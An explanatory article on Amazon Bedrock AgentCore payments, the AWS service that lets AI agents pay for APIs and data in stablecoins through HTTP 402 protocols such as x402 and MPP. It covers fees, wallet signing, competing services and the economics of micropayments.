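# Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Payments: how AWS lets AI agents pay for APIs and data

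## What AWS launched and the terms needed to follow it

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, that lets AI agents pay for data, software tools and web pages while they work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as calling tools, to complete a task. AWS opened a preview of the service on May 7, 2026 and made it generally available on August 18. Most payments are tiny, often under a dollar and sometimes a fraction of a cent, according to AWS's developer guide, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. Agents pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep their value fixed. The money belongs to the end user, the person or firm the agent spends it for.

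### One purchase in the middle of a task

Heurist AI, a company that sells infrastructure for AI applications, is building a research agent on the service. Suppose a customer asks such an agent to analyse a listed company and allows it to spend up to one dollar on the job. Partway through, the agent needs current share prices, and it finds a data provider that charges two cents per request. (The sums here are invented; the steps are the real ones.)

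1. The agent requests the prices from the provider's server.
2. The server returns HTTP 402, the web status code for "Payment Required", along with the price and the terms of payment.
3. AgentCore payments checks that two cents fits within what remains of the dollar, and then has the customer's wallet sign a payment.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed data, the payment proof, attached.
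5. The provider's server checks the proof and returns the prices, and the agent carries on with the analysis.

The customer gave permission once, before the task began, and did not approve the individual purchase. Nobody opened an account with the data provider. The language model plays little part in the payment, because ordinary code around it handles the 402 response. If the provider had asked for more than the remaining budget, AgentCore payments would not have signed the payment, and the agent would have had to find a cheaper source or do without the data.

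### Agents, APIs and AgentCore

The provider in this example sells through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to request data or work from another. To use a paid API, a developer ordinarily opens an account with the seller, registers a card and receives a key, a secret string that identifies the account with every request. This works well enough when the developer knows the suppliers while writing the program. But an agent may choose a supplier only in the middle of a task, and its developer cannot open accounts in advance with every company the agent might need.

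Agents also use MCP servers, which offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common format in which a server lists its tools and describes each one in words. The model reads these descriptions, so the agent can use a tool even if the agent's developer wrote no specific code for it. Sellers can charge for calls to an MCP server, as they can for API calls.

Bedrock is AWS's service for running language models from various companies on Amazon's machines. SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds agentic payment features to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes AgentCore as a suite of tools for building and maintaining agents. AgentCore also works with models from outside Bedrock. It already had components for storing credentials (Identity), connecting agents to outside tools (Gateway), giving agents a web browser, and recording logs and measurements (Observability), and the payment service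 relies on all of them. A developer whose agent already runs on AgentCore can therefore add payments to the existing set-up, which AWS says takes a few lines of code.

### Stablecoins, wallets and signatures

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common, under rules that make past entries extremely hard to change. The entries move tokens from one address to another. Many tokens change in price from day to day, which makes them awkward for paying a two-cent bill. A stablecoin is a token designed to hold a steady value. The most important one here is USDC, which the company Circle issues to be worth one US dollar, so the share-price data in the example costs 0.02 USDC.

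A wallet holds a private key, a secret number that controls the tokens at a particular address. The tokens themselves exist only as entries on the ledger. To pay, the wallet uses the key to compute a digital signature on a message, such as an instruction to move 0.02 USDC from one address to another. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key. The check fails if even one digit of the message has changed, and the signature does not reveal the private key. A seller can therefore accept a payment from a buyer it doesn't know, without a card number or an account.

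The same property makes access to signing dangerous, since anyone who can get a wallet's signature can spend what is in it. AWS keeps that access away from the language model. A secure store holds the developer's credentials for the wallet company. According to AWS's *Technical deep dive* (2026), AgentCore Identity issues access tokens without exposing those credentials. AgentCore payments then uses these tokens to request a signature from the wallet company.

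In its setup guide, AWS calls the end user's wallet a "payment instrument". It uses "payment session" for a period with an expiry time and a spending limit. The one-dollar research job above would be one payment session.

### From preview to general availability

The May 7 preview was limited to four AWS regions: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Sydney, according to AWS's official notice, *Agents that transact* (2026). Agents could pay only sellers that accepted x402, an open protocol started by Coinbase that attaches payment terms and a signed stablecoin payment to an HTTP 402 exchange. They could also search the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of services that take x402 payments, which then listed more than 10,000.

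AWS made the service generally available for production use on August 18. *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (AWS, 2026) lists several additions. The service now supports a second standard, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe wrote with Tempo, a payments-blockchain company. It also supports x402's "upto" scheme, in which the agent agrees to a maximum charge and the seller bills for actual use at the end. This suits sellers of language-model output, who cannot know how long an answer will be before the model produces it. Developers can now create Coinbase credentials inside the AWS console with a "Quick Create" button. Those who prefer Privy, Stripe's wallet subsidiary, still get their credentials from Privy's dashboard.

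The last addition was a curated version of the Bazaar. AWS had already called the catalogue "curated" in May, and by August it had given some criteria. In the accompanying blog post, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, AWS says it selects entries by social proof, availability and the quality of their descriptions and metadata.

In its long launch post from May, *Agents that transact*, AWS described micropayments as a first step. It planned to add flights, hotels and purchases from shops once it had, among other things, better ways to verify what the buyer intended.

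### Who supplies what

AWS's software coordinates the payment by reading the seller's payment request, checking the budget, requesting the signature, producing the proof and logging the result. For the wallet, the developer chooses an outside provider, either Coinbase (the cryptocurrency exchange) or Privy. End users fund the wallet with stablecoins or a bank card, and must explicitly authorise the agent before it can spend anything.

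Coinbase has a much larger role than Privy, the other wallet company. Besides its wallet, it contributes x402, the Bazaar, and the facilitator, a service that checks signed payments for sellers and submits them to the blockchain. At the preview stage, even an agent with a Privy wallet paid through a protocol Coinbase had created and looked for sellers in a catalogue Coinbase ran. MPP reduced this dependence on Coinbase in August, since one of its two authors is Privy's parent company.

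The partners said openly what they hoped to gain. Brian Foster, who leads infrastructure growth and strategy at Coinbase, predicted in AWS's launch post that there would soon be "more AI agents transacting than humans", and wanted developers on AWS to have Coinbase's stablecoin infrastructure and x402 available by then. Henri Stern, Privy's chief executive, said in a statement also published by Stripe that agents "need a way to hold and spend money" if they are to matter economically. Stern said he wanted to make stablecoin wallets easily available to AgentCore developers. Stripe had a further interest because it was already working with AWS towards payments in ordinary currency, which is Stripe's main business. These statements come from companies with something to sell, and Foster gave no date or figure for his prediction. They do explain why two competitors agreed to be offered in the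 same menu, since each gets access to developers who already build on AWS.

### The claim to be first

AWS called its launch the "first managed payment capabilities purpose-built for autonomous agents" and repeated the claim in its weekly news post of May 11 (AWS, 2026). "Managed" means that AWS runs the software and the developer only configures it. Several large companies offered something similar that spring, so whether the claim holds depends on how broadly one interprets "payment capabilities".

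The most similar service is Pay.sh, which the Solana Foundation (2026), the organisation behind the Solana blockchain, launched with Google Cloud on May 5, two days before AWS's launch. Agents use this gateway to find APIs, including Google's Gemini models and BigQuery database, and pay for them per request in stablecoins. They need no account or subscription with the seller, according to The Block's *Google Cloud, Solana Foundation roll out new pay-as-you-go system for AI agents* (2026). The agent paying two cents to look up a share price would make almost the same purchase through Pay.sh. AWS differs by running the payment inside the platform where the developer already operates the agent, under the same identity system and in the same logs.

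Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, is the more awkward case for AWS because it announced a managed way for agents to pay, with a built-in spending limit, a week before AWS announced its own. On April 30, Cloudflare (2026) said that agents could open a Cloudflare account for their user, register a domain and start a paid subscription through a system it had designed with Stripe. Stripe gives the seller a payment token instead of the user's card details and by default caps an agent's spending at $100 a month with any one provider. The system is narrower than AWS's in one respect, because the agent buys from a catalogue of participating providers and gets an account with each, whereas an x402 payment needs no account.

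Cloudflare also has an Agents SDK, a toolkit for programmers that supports both x402 and MPP, according to its *Agentic Payments*, but developers have to use it to build payments into their own software. In a private trial of "pay per crawl", the company let automated crawlers read paid web pages and settle one combined bill a day by card or bank account, according to Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*.

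Microsoft's Copilot Checkout is a different sort of product because the buyer is a person using a chat. PPC Land's *Microsoft launches checkout inside Copilot as AI commerce battle intensifies* dates it to January 8, 2026 and describes shoppers completing a purchase without leaving the conversation. At launch they could buy from Etsy sellers and from brands such as Urban Outfitters, with Stripe handling the payment, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and Stripe bring shopping checkout directly into Copilot chat*. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which The Decoder also covers, doesn't contradict AWS's claim either, because AP2 is a published standard and the claim concerns a running service.

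Circle (2026) released its Agent Stack on May 11, four days too late to dispute the claim. It includes wallets that follow spending rules, a marketplace of services for agents, and transfers of USDC as small as a ten-thousandth of a cent. Circle issues USDC, the stablecoin that AgentCore payments mostly uses, and with this release it also became a competitor.

AWS was probably the first large cloud company to combine wallet access, protocol handling, a spending limit and logs in one service within its own agent platform, for payments to any seller that accepts the protocol. Its claim to be first is wrong if it means that nobody had offered agents a managed way to pay before May 7. The Paypers' *AWS launches AgentCore payments with Stripe and Coinbase* made a more modest claim, that no major cloud platform had previously put crypto micropayments directly into its developer tools, but even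 that is debatable because Pay.sh launched two days earlier.

### Which customers pay with it

The May launch post names several well-known companies, but only one, Heurist AI, had agents spending money or was about to. Its customers set a budget for a piece of financial research, and the agent buys data on markets, news and social sentiment. Thomson Reuters, PGA TOUR and Cox Automotive appear as users of AgentCore, the wider platform. AWS wrote that agents like theirs "can also transact" from now on, which describes a new option rather than existing use. Warner Bros. Discovery said it was exploring the service and was largely interested in whether agents might one day help sell live sports and major film and television releases.

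By August more companies, mostly small ones, were using the service. Anchor Browser, which runs web browsers for agents, had integrated it so that its customers' agents could get past paywalls. SpreadX used it in its product Incarna to buy language-model output call by call through BlockRun, a payment layer. Elsa AI, like Heurist, was using it for financial research. Travala, a travel company, had built it into its MCP servers so that people could book hotels from within assistants such as Claude. Hotel bookings cost much more than the fractions of a cent that AWS had started with. None of these companies said in AWS's announcements how many payments its agents had made, or for how much.

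## Why payments of a few cents need a different method

A micropayment is a payment so small that a fixed card fee would take much or all of it, which usually means less than a dollar. Andrew Odlyzko's *The case against micropayments* (2003) uses the word more narrowly, for systems in which the buyer pays at the moment of purchase. Electricity bills don't count under this definition, because the meter records tiny amounts of use but the customer pays once a month.

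The narrower definition separates micropayments from the other ways a seller of share prices can charge. With a subscription, the buyer pays perhaps $20 a month and requests as many prices as the plan allows. With prepaid credit, the buyer deposits $10 and the seller deducts two cents per request. With metered billing, the seller counts the requests and sends an invoice at the end of the month. Prepaid credit and metered billing let the seller charge two cents per request, but only a micropayment transfers the two cents each time.

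In May, AWS argued that agents need stablecoins because agents buy in small units, cards charge a fixed fee per payment, and stablecoin transfers cost little. Each premise is true of some purchases, but a buyer can often combine many small purchases into one bill, which weakens the conclusion.

### The fixed fee on a card payment

Some sellers charge agents very little. CoinGecko, which sells cryptocurrency data, charges one cent per API request, according to Coinbase's *CoinGecko turns crypto market data into an onchain, pay‑per‑use utility with x402*. Coinbase's *FAQ* describes a tenth of a cent per request as a common pattern. But plenty of useful data costs more. In AWS's example of a research assistant, the agent buys a financial data query for $0.50, a supply-chain report for $1.20 and a benchmark dataset for $0.80, each from a different seller.

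*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stripe's standard rate for online card payments in the United States is 2.9% plus $0.30. The seller pays this fee out of the price.

| Purchase | Price | Card fee | Fee as share of price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One API call | $0.01 | $0.30 | about 3,000% |
| Financial data query | $0.50 | $0.31 | 63% |
| Benchmark dataset | $0.80 | $0.32 | 40% |
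| Supply-chain report | $1.20 | $0.33 | 28% |
| All three research purchases, charged separately | $2.50 | $0.97 | 39% |
| All three research purchases, as one charge | $2.50 | $0.37 | 15% |

The percentage part of the fee comes to seven cents on the three research purchases, whether the sellers charge separately or together. Combining the purchases saves two fixed fees, or 60 cents, but requires a company to collect the $2.50 and pay the three sellers their shares. Cards are impractical for a one-cent call because the fee is thirty times the price. The fee falls below 5% only when a single charge is more than about $14.

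Visa, whose business depends on cards, agrees that fixed fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic. It expects agents to use cards for purchases such as flights and subscriptions, and stablecoins for small payments between programs. AWS now divides its service similarly. For shop purchases, it offers checkout through Stripe, PayPal and Amazon Pay, and the payment company charges its usual fee.

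Card fees also pay for fraud protection and a way to dispute charges. *Bajillion* (O'Grady and Policharla, 2026) argues that these are worth little on a tiny purchase, because resolving a dispute costs far more than the payment. A cheated buyer is better off not using that seller again. Both authors work at Commonware, a blockchain company, so they may have an interest in this conclusion, but the cost comparison is hard to fault for any single payment of a cent.

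### What a stablecoin payment costs

A blockchain charges a fee for recording a transfer, known as gas on Ethereum and similar networks. The fee depends on the computing work involved, which is the same for a one-cent transfer as for a thousand-dollar one. Fees also vary widely between blockchains. *A402* (2026) calculates that 100 x402 payments on Ethereum's main chain would cost $95.02, or about 95 cents each, assuming a fairly ordinary gas price and ether at $2,000. That is about three times the fixed fee on a card payment. Stablecoin transfers are therefore cheap only on networks with lower fees, such as Base and Solana, which carry most x402 payments.

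The facilitator submits the signed payment and pays this fee, called gas, according to Coinbase's *Facilitator* and *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), so neither the agent's side nor the seller pays it directly. Coinbase checks payments for free and charges the seller $0.001 per blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 each month, according to its *CDP Facilitator*.

Signing a payment costs more than using the facilitator. AWS adds no charge for payments, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, but the developer pays the wallet company a fee each time AgentCore payments has a payment signed. Coinbase's fee is half a cent. Its *Pricing* page for wallets lists the first 5,000 operations each month as free, but AWS's worked example doesn't deduct them.

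Privy's *Pricing that scales with your business* lists a larger free allowance of 50,000 signatures a month. Beyond that, a developer on the published terms pays a $2,000 base fee plus one cent per additional signature, while large customers can negotiate rates as low as a tenth of a cent. At 40,000 payments a month, the signatures would be free with Privy and cost $175 with Coinbase, if Coinbase's free allowance applies. At 60,000, they would cost $2,100 with Privy and $275 with Coinbase.

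End users also have to get stablecoins into the wallet. They can pay by card, and Coinbase's *Pricing* page for its developer products says "exchange fees apply for users" without giving a rate. If the conversion costs as much as an ordinary Stripe card payment, the fee on a $20 top-up would be 88 cents, or 4.4%. The user would still pay the card's fixed fee, but only once per top-up, which can cover as many as 2,000 one-cent purchases.

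Here is the full cost of one such purchase with a Coinbase wallet, once the free allowances have run out:

| Charge | Who pays it | Cost on a one-cent call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wallet signature | Developer | $0.005 |
| Coinbase's facilitator | Seller | $0.001 |
| Blockchain fee | Facilitator | nothing further for buyer or seller |
| Card money into USDC (assumed 4.4%) | End user | about $0.0004 |
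| AWS's own payment charge | Nobody | $0 |

The total is about $0.0064, which is about a fiftieth of the card fee but 64% of the price of the data. For a call priced at a tenth of a cent, the signature and the facilitator alone would cost six times as much as the call. At these list prices, payments below one cent are economically viable only within the free allowances, although AWS says that stablecoins make them viable. Sample code in the same AWS post pays half a cent for an AI-written joke, the same amount Coinbase charges for the signature.

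Signing fees add much less to the cost in the worked example on AWS's price page because the purchases are larger. A financial firm's 200 agents make 270,000 payments in a month and incur $1,350 in signing fees. AWS puts the firm's spending on data at $675,000, but the formula printed beside that figure gives $225,000, or about 83 cents per payment. Using the $225,000 figure, signing adds 0.6% to the cost. If each payment were one cent, the firm would spend $2,700 on data and the same $1,350 on signing.

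### When one bill is enough

The same price page has the best counterexample to the argument for stablecoins. AWS sells agents a web search for 0.7 cents (after 5,000 free ones a month) and a written answer with citations for one cent. A call through Gateway, the component that connects agents to tools, costs 0.0005 cents. AWS adds all of these charges to the customer's ordinary bill, without a blockchain. This works because the customer already has an AWS account and buys from AWS repeatedly.

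The financial firm in AWS's example is in much the same position. If its 270,000 monthly purchases go to a few dozen data companies, it could ask each for a monthly invoice. A small developer whose agent calls one language model all day could buy credit in advance. Coinbase tells sellers who use x402 that they can also meter usage or issue prepaid credits, and request payment only when a buyer passes a limit.

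Bundling doesn't work when an agent buys only once from each of many sellers. For example, an agent might buy one two-cent answer from each of fifty sellers. If each seller required a $5 deposit, the end user would tie up $250 to buy $1 worth of data. If each seller sent an invoice payable by card, the fixed fees would total $15, at 30 cents per payment. Someone would also have to open fifty accounts in the middle of the task, and sellers who bill later would have to trust a program they know nothing about. With a Coinbase wallet, the signatures and facilitator fees for all fifty purchases total 30 cents.

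An intermediary can solve part of this by collecting small charges for many sellers and billing the buyer once. Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" trial and MilliCent, a system that Digital Equipment Corporation developed in the 1990s, both worked this way. MilliCent buyers made occasional larger payments to a broker and received digital scrip for small purchases. But every seller has to accept the same intermediary, and an agent may need to buy from a seller that hasn't joined. With x402, the seller only has to accept the protocol.

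An agent's wallet is also a prepaid balance, but unrelated sellers accept it. Money can sit unused in separate wallets, as it does in separate accounts. In *AgentBank*, Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues (2026) tested a pooled account from which many agents spend within set limits, and found that it cut idle money by 52–77% compared with a wallet for each agent.

Bundling has also returned in stablecoin systems. x402 has a "batch-settlement" scheme in which the seller collects signed vouchers and claims them together. According to Coinbase, one blockchain transaction can cover thousands of payments. This makes the facilitator's fee per payment very small, but if a Coinbase wallet signs every voucher, the half-cent signing fee still applies.

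Payment channels are an older version of the same idea. The buyer locks up money for one seller, makes many payments off the blockchain and settles the total at the end. O'Grady and Policharla object that an agent must fund each service separately, as with prepaid credit, and pay a blockchain fee to open each channel. They propose an operator that handles payments between many buyers and sellers and periodically records only the net result. Their protocol prevents the operator from taking more than a buyer has signed for. A dishonest operator could still leave out a payment. The seller could then prove the omission and halt the system, but would not recover that payment.

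So the need for stablecoins comes mostly from the number of unfamiliar sellers, and small prices alone don't establish it. The people promoting these systems haven't done enough to measure how often agents buy from strangers. In their survey of work on AI and cryptocurrency, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) say the industry has so far mostly shown that its systems work, and call on it to show in numbers that they beat centralised payment for agents.

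### Why people didn't want micropayments

Companies have been trying to sell web pages for pennies since the 1990s, with little success. Visa attributes this to card fees, which left the web dependent on advertising. The computer scientist Nick Szabo instead argued in *The Mental Accounting Barrier to Micropayments* (1996) that deciding whether something is worth two cents can take the buyer more effort than two cents is worth.

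Szabo, in *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*, developed this three years later by assuming that the payment system costs nothing and asking what would still put buyers off. People who pay per page don't know what the month will cost, whereas a flat fee gives them a kind of insurance. Buyers also can't easily judge what they are getting, since they have to pay for an article before they can read it. Even if they knew the monthly cost and the quality of the product, they would still have to weigh each purchase against everything else they might want. Better payment technology doesn't remove any of these obstacles. Szabo observed that people don't study their electricity bills appliance by appliance, though they could, because the savings aren't worth the mental effort.

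Odlyzko had evidence that customers dislike paying by use even when it is cheaper. AOL, then a large internet provider, replaced hourly charges with a flat monthly fee in 1996. One customer complained that she was being cheated by the hourly rate, learned that the flat fee would cost her more, and still felt cheated. Subscribers' average time online tripled over the following year. Odlyzko also expected cards to handle smaller and smaller payments, leaving little room for other payment methods. That hasn't happened at Stripe's standard rate, which includes a fixed 30-cent fee.

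The end user decides on a budget once, and the agent makes the remaining decisions. Unlike a person, it doesn't get tired of deciding or resent being charged for each use. This removes much of Szabo's objection, but Szabo had already considered "intelligent agents" as a solution and doubted it for two reasons. People had no simple way to tell software what they wanted, and they couldn't easily check whether an agent programmed by someone else was acting for them or for the seller.

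Language models have largely dealt with the first difficulty when the need is easy to put into words, such as "today's share price". They help less with tastes that people recognise only when they see the product. The second difficulty remains, because a long list of one-cent charges is no easier to read than it was in the 1990s. Szabo warned that a summary bill could hide a "salami" fraud, in which a seller takes a trivial sum from each of many customers.

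Szabo also discussed spending limits, using the phone card as an example. A limit protects the rest of the buyer's money, but the buyer may run out of what they are buying. An agent with a one-dollar budget has the same problem if it spends the dollar before it finishes the analysis.

Odlyzko's arguments about sellers don't depend on human fatigue. Sellers often earn more from a bundle, because customers value different parts of it and one price can attract them all. A flat fee also encourages people to use the product more, which suits a seller when each extra use costs it almost nothing. This is true of a news archive whether its readers are people or programs, so it may still prefer subscriptions. A company selling language-model output has a stronger reason to charge by use, since every answer uses computing time.

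### What a decision costs an agent

An agent's decisions still cost money, because the developer pays for the text that the model reads and writes. Providers price that text in tokens, which here are fragments of words, not blockchain tokens. As a rough guide to the cost, AWS charges $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.00 per million written for the model it uses to grade agents' work.

Suppose an agent reads 5,000 tokens about the task and a seller's offer, then writes 300 tokens to reach a decision. At those rates the decision costs $0.0013, or 13% of the price of a one-cent call. Another example on the same AWS page uses rates nine times higher, which would raise the cost of the decision to about 1.2 cents, more than the data itself costs. A developer can avoid most of this cost by letting ordinary code approve any purchase below a set price. But an agent has to read several offers to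 compare sellers, and for a one-cent purchase that can easily cost more than choosing the cheapest seller saves.

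## How an agent is asked to pay: HTTP 402, x402 and MPP

An agent that has never dealt with a seller must learn the price, currency and recipient from the seller's reply. The web has had the 402 status code for such a reply since the 1990s, but the HTTP standard reserved it for future use and did not define how a server should state its price or how a buyer should pay.

L402, from Lightning Labs, was an early attempt to fill this gap. An L402 server returns an access token and a bill for a small bitcoin payment. The token works only with a secret number attached, which the buyer receives by paying the bill. An L402 buyer therefore pays before repeating its request, whereas an x402 buyer repeats its request with a signed permission to collect the payment, and the money moves afterwards.

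### One x402 payment, step by step

Take the research agent again, which needs share prices that cost two cents. Under the x402 specification, the purchase goes as follows.

1. The agent requests the prices from the seller's server.
2. The server returns HTTP 402 and puts its terms in a header, a labelled line that accompanies a web message. It may list several offers, such as one on Base and one on Solana.
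3. Software on the agent's side picks an offer it can pay, and the end user's wallet signs an authorisation for two cents. Nothing has reached the blockchain, so there is no blockchain fee.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation, the payment proof, in a second header.
5. The seller's server forwards the proof to a facilitator, which checks it. This costs no blockchain fee either.
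6. The server instructs the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the fee.
7. The server returns the prices, along with the identifier of the blockchain transaction.

Sellers can swap the last two steps. In the documentation for the Monad blockchain, the server delivers first and settles afterwards. A library for the Elixir programming language, published on Hex, settles just before it sends the response, and doesn't settle if the seller's program returned an error. The order determines who bears the loss when a later step fails. An agent that already knows a seller's terms can also skip the first two steps and attach payment to its first request, according to the x402 project's introduction.

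In step 5 the facilitator checks that the signature is valid, that the wallet holds enough money, that the amount covers the price, that the authorisation hasn't expired and that its details match the seller's terms. It also simulates the transfer. A seller can do these checks itself, but then it has to run its own connection to the blockchain. Cloudflare describes the facilitator as optional but recommended.

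API Evangelist, a site about API standards, objects that x402 makes sellers trust a new intermediary, the facilitator. The wallet's signature limits this risk because it covers only one recipient and one amount. Spark's *x402* points out that even a hacked facilitator could not redirect the money or take more. It could still report a worthless payment as valid, causing the seller to give away its data, or fail to submit a valid payment. Sellers can depend less on any one facilitator by using several.

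### The terms in a payment request

AWS's *Process a payment*, a guide for developers, contains a sample of the terms a seller might send:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| scheme | exact | The price is fixed |
| network | eip155:84532 | Base Sepolia, a test version of the Base blockchain |
| amount | 100000 | $0.10, in the smallest units of USDC |
| asset | an address starting 0x036C | The USDC token on that network |
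| payTo | an address starting 0x9993 | The seller's wallet |
| maxTimeoutSeconds | 300 | Five minutes to complete the payment |
| extra | USDC, version 2 | Details the wallet needs to compute a valid signature |

The amount is a whole number of the token's smallest units. USDC has six decimal places, so one dollar is 1,000,000 units and the sample's 100,000 units are ten cents. Software that displays the price to a person needs the token's number of decimal places, because the amount field doesn't include it.

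The network field in AWS's sample names a test network, where tokens are worthless, so running the sample spends no real money. The real Base network is eip155:8453, one digit shorter than the test network's identifier. To accept real payments, a seller has to change both the network field and the token's address, since USDC has a different address on each network.

The seller also sends the web address of what it is selling, and often a description, but the wallet's signature covers neither. The payment proof therefore shows that the wallet authorized a payment of ten cents to a certain address before a certain time, but not what the payment was for.

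### What the wallet signs

To move tokens on Ethereum or a similar network, the holder normally submits a transaction and pays the fee in the network's own currency. An agent holding USDC on Ethereum would also need some ether. *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020), which x402's documents call EIP-3009, proposed a way around this in which the holder signs a message and someone else submits it and pays the fee.

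The message specifies the payer, the recipient, the amount, and the earliest and latest times at which the transfer may happen. In the x402 specification's example, these times are 65 seconds apart. The message also includes a nonce, a random number that identifies this one authorisation. Anyone can submit the signed message to the token's contract, the program on the blockchain that keeps the balances. The contract checks the signature and the times, moves the money and marks the nonce as used, so it rejects the same message if someone submits it again.

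Kim and colleagues chose random nonces so that payments can be processed in any order. If payments are numbered in sequence, one that is processed before its turn fails. For example, if a holder signs payments 3, 4 and 5 and the network processes them in the order 4, 5, 3, only payment 3 succeeds. An agent that buys from three sellers at once, through three facilitators, can't control the order in which the facilitators submit the payments.

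As with a cheque, the money stays in the wallet until someone presents the signed authorisation. Suppose a wallet holds ten cents and signs two ten-cent payments to different sellers within the same minute. Both signatures are valid, and if both facilitators check the balance before either payment settles, both will find enough money. But only the first transfer to reach the blockchain will succeed.

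AWS's software handles a payment only up to the wallet's signature. *ProcessPayment*, AWS's technical reference for the call that makes a payment, lists one possible status, PROOF_GENERATED, which means the wallet has signed. A developer can't tell from this status whether the seller received the money.

On Solana, the buyer's side instead prepares a token transfer for the facilitator to submit, and the amount must equal the price exactly. Because the facilitator pays the fee for a transaction that a stranger wrote, x402 requires it to cap the fee rate and check that the transaction doesn't otherwise draw on the facilitator's funds.

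### A fixed price or a ceiling

Under the "exact" scheme in AWS's sample, the wallet authorises the advertised price and the seller collects that amount. This suits a share price or a news article but is a poor fit for language-model output, which varies in length.

x402's *Payment Schemes* describes "upto", which sets only a ceiling, as the scheme for such cases. Coinbase put it into service on April 9, 2026, according to ForkLog (2026), though it was still rare in June.

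thirdweb's *Dynamic pricing for x402 resources* has a sample for a seller of model output, with a ceiling of $0.10 per request and a price of $0.00001 per token of text. Suppose an agent sends this seller a question:

1. The server returns HTTP 402 with the "upto" scheme and a maximum of $0.10.
2. The wallet signs for up to $0.10, and no money moves.
3. The facilitator confirms that the authorisation is valid for the full ten cents.
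4. The model writes an answer of 4,000 tokens, and the server works out a charge of $0.04.
5. The server instructs the facilitator to collect $0.04, and the other six cents stay in the wallet.

A 300-token answer would cost $0.003. A 12,000-token answer would cost $0.12, but the seller can collect only $0.10, so it has to stop the model at 10,000 tokens or give the rest away. Under "exact", the seller would have to set one price before the model started. If it chose $0.10 to cover long answers, the buyer of the 300-token answer would pay about 33 times as much as under "upto".

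An EIP-3009 signature can't support "upto" because the signed message includes the exact amount. Wallets instead sign a different kind of message, for a contract called Permit2, according to Fireblocks' *x402 Protocol Reference*. The seller can use each signature for only one charge, according to a post on DEV Community. If the final charge is zero, nothing goes to the blockchain and the authorisation expires.

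Permit2 brings back a risk that EIP-3009 avoids. Before Permit2 can move a wallet's tokens, the owner has to approve the contract, usually once and without a limit. Kim and colleagues criticised such unlimited approvals because an attacker who finds a fault in the approved contract may be able to take far more than one payment.

The buyer also has to trust the seller's token count. A seller that bills the 4,000-token answer as 9,000 tokens collects $0.09, and the signature authorizes that charge. The agent could estimate the length of the answer it received, but not the length of any hidden text the model wrote before answering. The ceiling limits the loss on each request to $0.10.

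### What changed in version 2

Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025. *Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) announced a second version on December 11 and reported more than 100 million payments by then. The new version changed the messages but kept the main steps of a payment.

In version 1 of x402, the server put its terms in the body of the 402 reply. Version 2 puts them in a PAYMENT-REQUIRED header, so a person who opens the same address in a browser can see an ordinary web page about how to pay. Version 2 also renamed the buyer's header from X-PAYMENT to PAYMENT-SIGNATURE, and the seller's confirmation header from X-PAYMENT-RESPONSE to PAYMENT-RESPONSE, because internet engineers now advise against names that start with "X-".

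In version 2, sellers also name networks in a format that other blockchain software already used, so "Base" became eip155:8453. The price field changed from "maxAmountRequired" to "amount", because the old name didn't suit every scheme, according to x402's *TypeScript v2 Changelog*. Buyers now return a copy of the offer they accept. Without it, a seller with several offers couldn't always tell which one a payment was for.

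Another addition, an optional extension, lets a wallet sign a message to prove that it has already paid for something. The server can then grant access without charging again.

Some sellers and buyers use different formats because x402 moved from version 1 to version 2. x402's *Migration Guide* says that version 2 servers can still accept payments from version 1 buyers and that the facilitator supports both versions. AWS's API call has a field for the version number.

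### Who governs x402

Coinbase no longer owns the protocol. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced on April 2 that a new x402 Foundation would take it over. The new foundation began full operation on July 14 with 40 members, according to a later notice from the Linux Foundation (2026). Coinbase's *x402 Foundation* dates both the completed handover and the 40 members to April, but according to the Linux Foundation's notice, the members joined between April and July.

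AWS is one of 17 premier members of the x402 Foundation. The others include Google, Cloudflare, Circle, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and American Express. Premier members have seats on the governing board, according to Solana Compass' *Linux Foundation Launches x402 Foundation as Open Standards Body*, so AWS and several companies with competing services have a say in the rules that AWS's service follows.

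The foundation reduces the risk that Coinbase will change the protocol to suit itself. It does less to reduce AWS's dependence on Coinbase for other parts of the service.

### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe sits on the x402 Foundation's board and also wrote the rival standard, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), with Tempo. Stripe and the investment firm Paradigm set Tempo up, so the two companies are not independent of each other. Tempo released the protocol and opened its blockchain on March 18 (Weiss, 2026, *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain*).

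An MPP purchase begins the same way, with a request and a 402 reply. MPP's *Protocol overview* calls the seller's terms a Challenge. The server puts the Challenge in the header that websites already use to ask for a login. Each Challenge contains an identifier, a payment method such as Tempo or Stripe, the type of payment, and an encoded request with the amount, currency and recipient. A server can send several Challenges at once, and the buyer picks one.

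The buyer then makes or authorises the payment and repeats its request. The new request includes a Credential, MPP's term for the payment proof, in the header that normally carries login details. If the Credential is valid, the server returns the data, usually with a Receipt. For a one-time payment, the buyer pays directly and needs no facilitator, according to the infrastructure company Dwellir.

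If the Credential is faulty, the server returns 402 again with a new Challenge, and the agent can try again. If the agent presents a Tempo payment that the seller has already used, the server returns 403, "Forbidden", without a new Challenge, because an automatic buyer might respond to another 402 by paying twice. Sellers keep 401, the usual code for a failed login, for problems unrelated to payment, as IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026) explains. Tempo and Stripe have submitted MPP's core as a draft to the IETF, which maintains many internet standards, but submitting a draft doesn't make it a standard.

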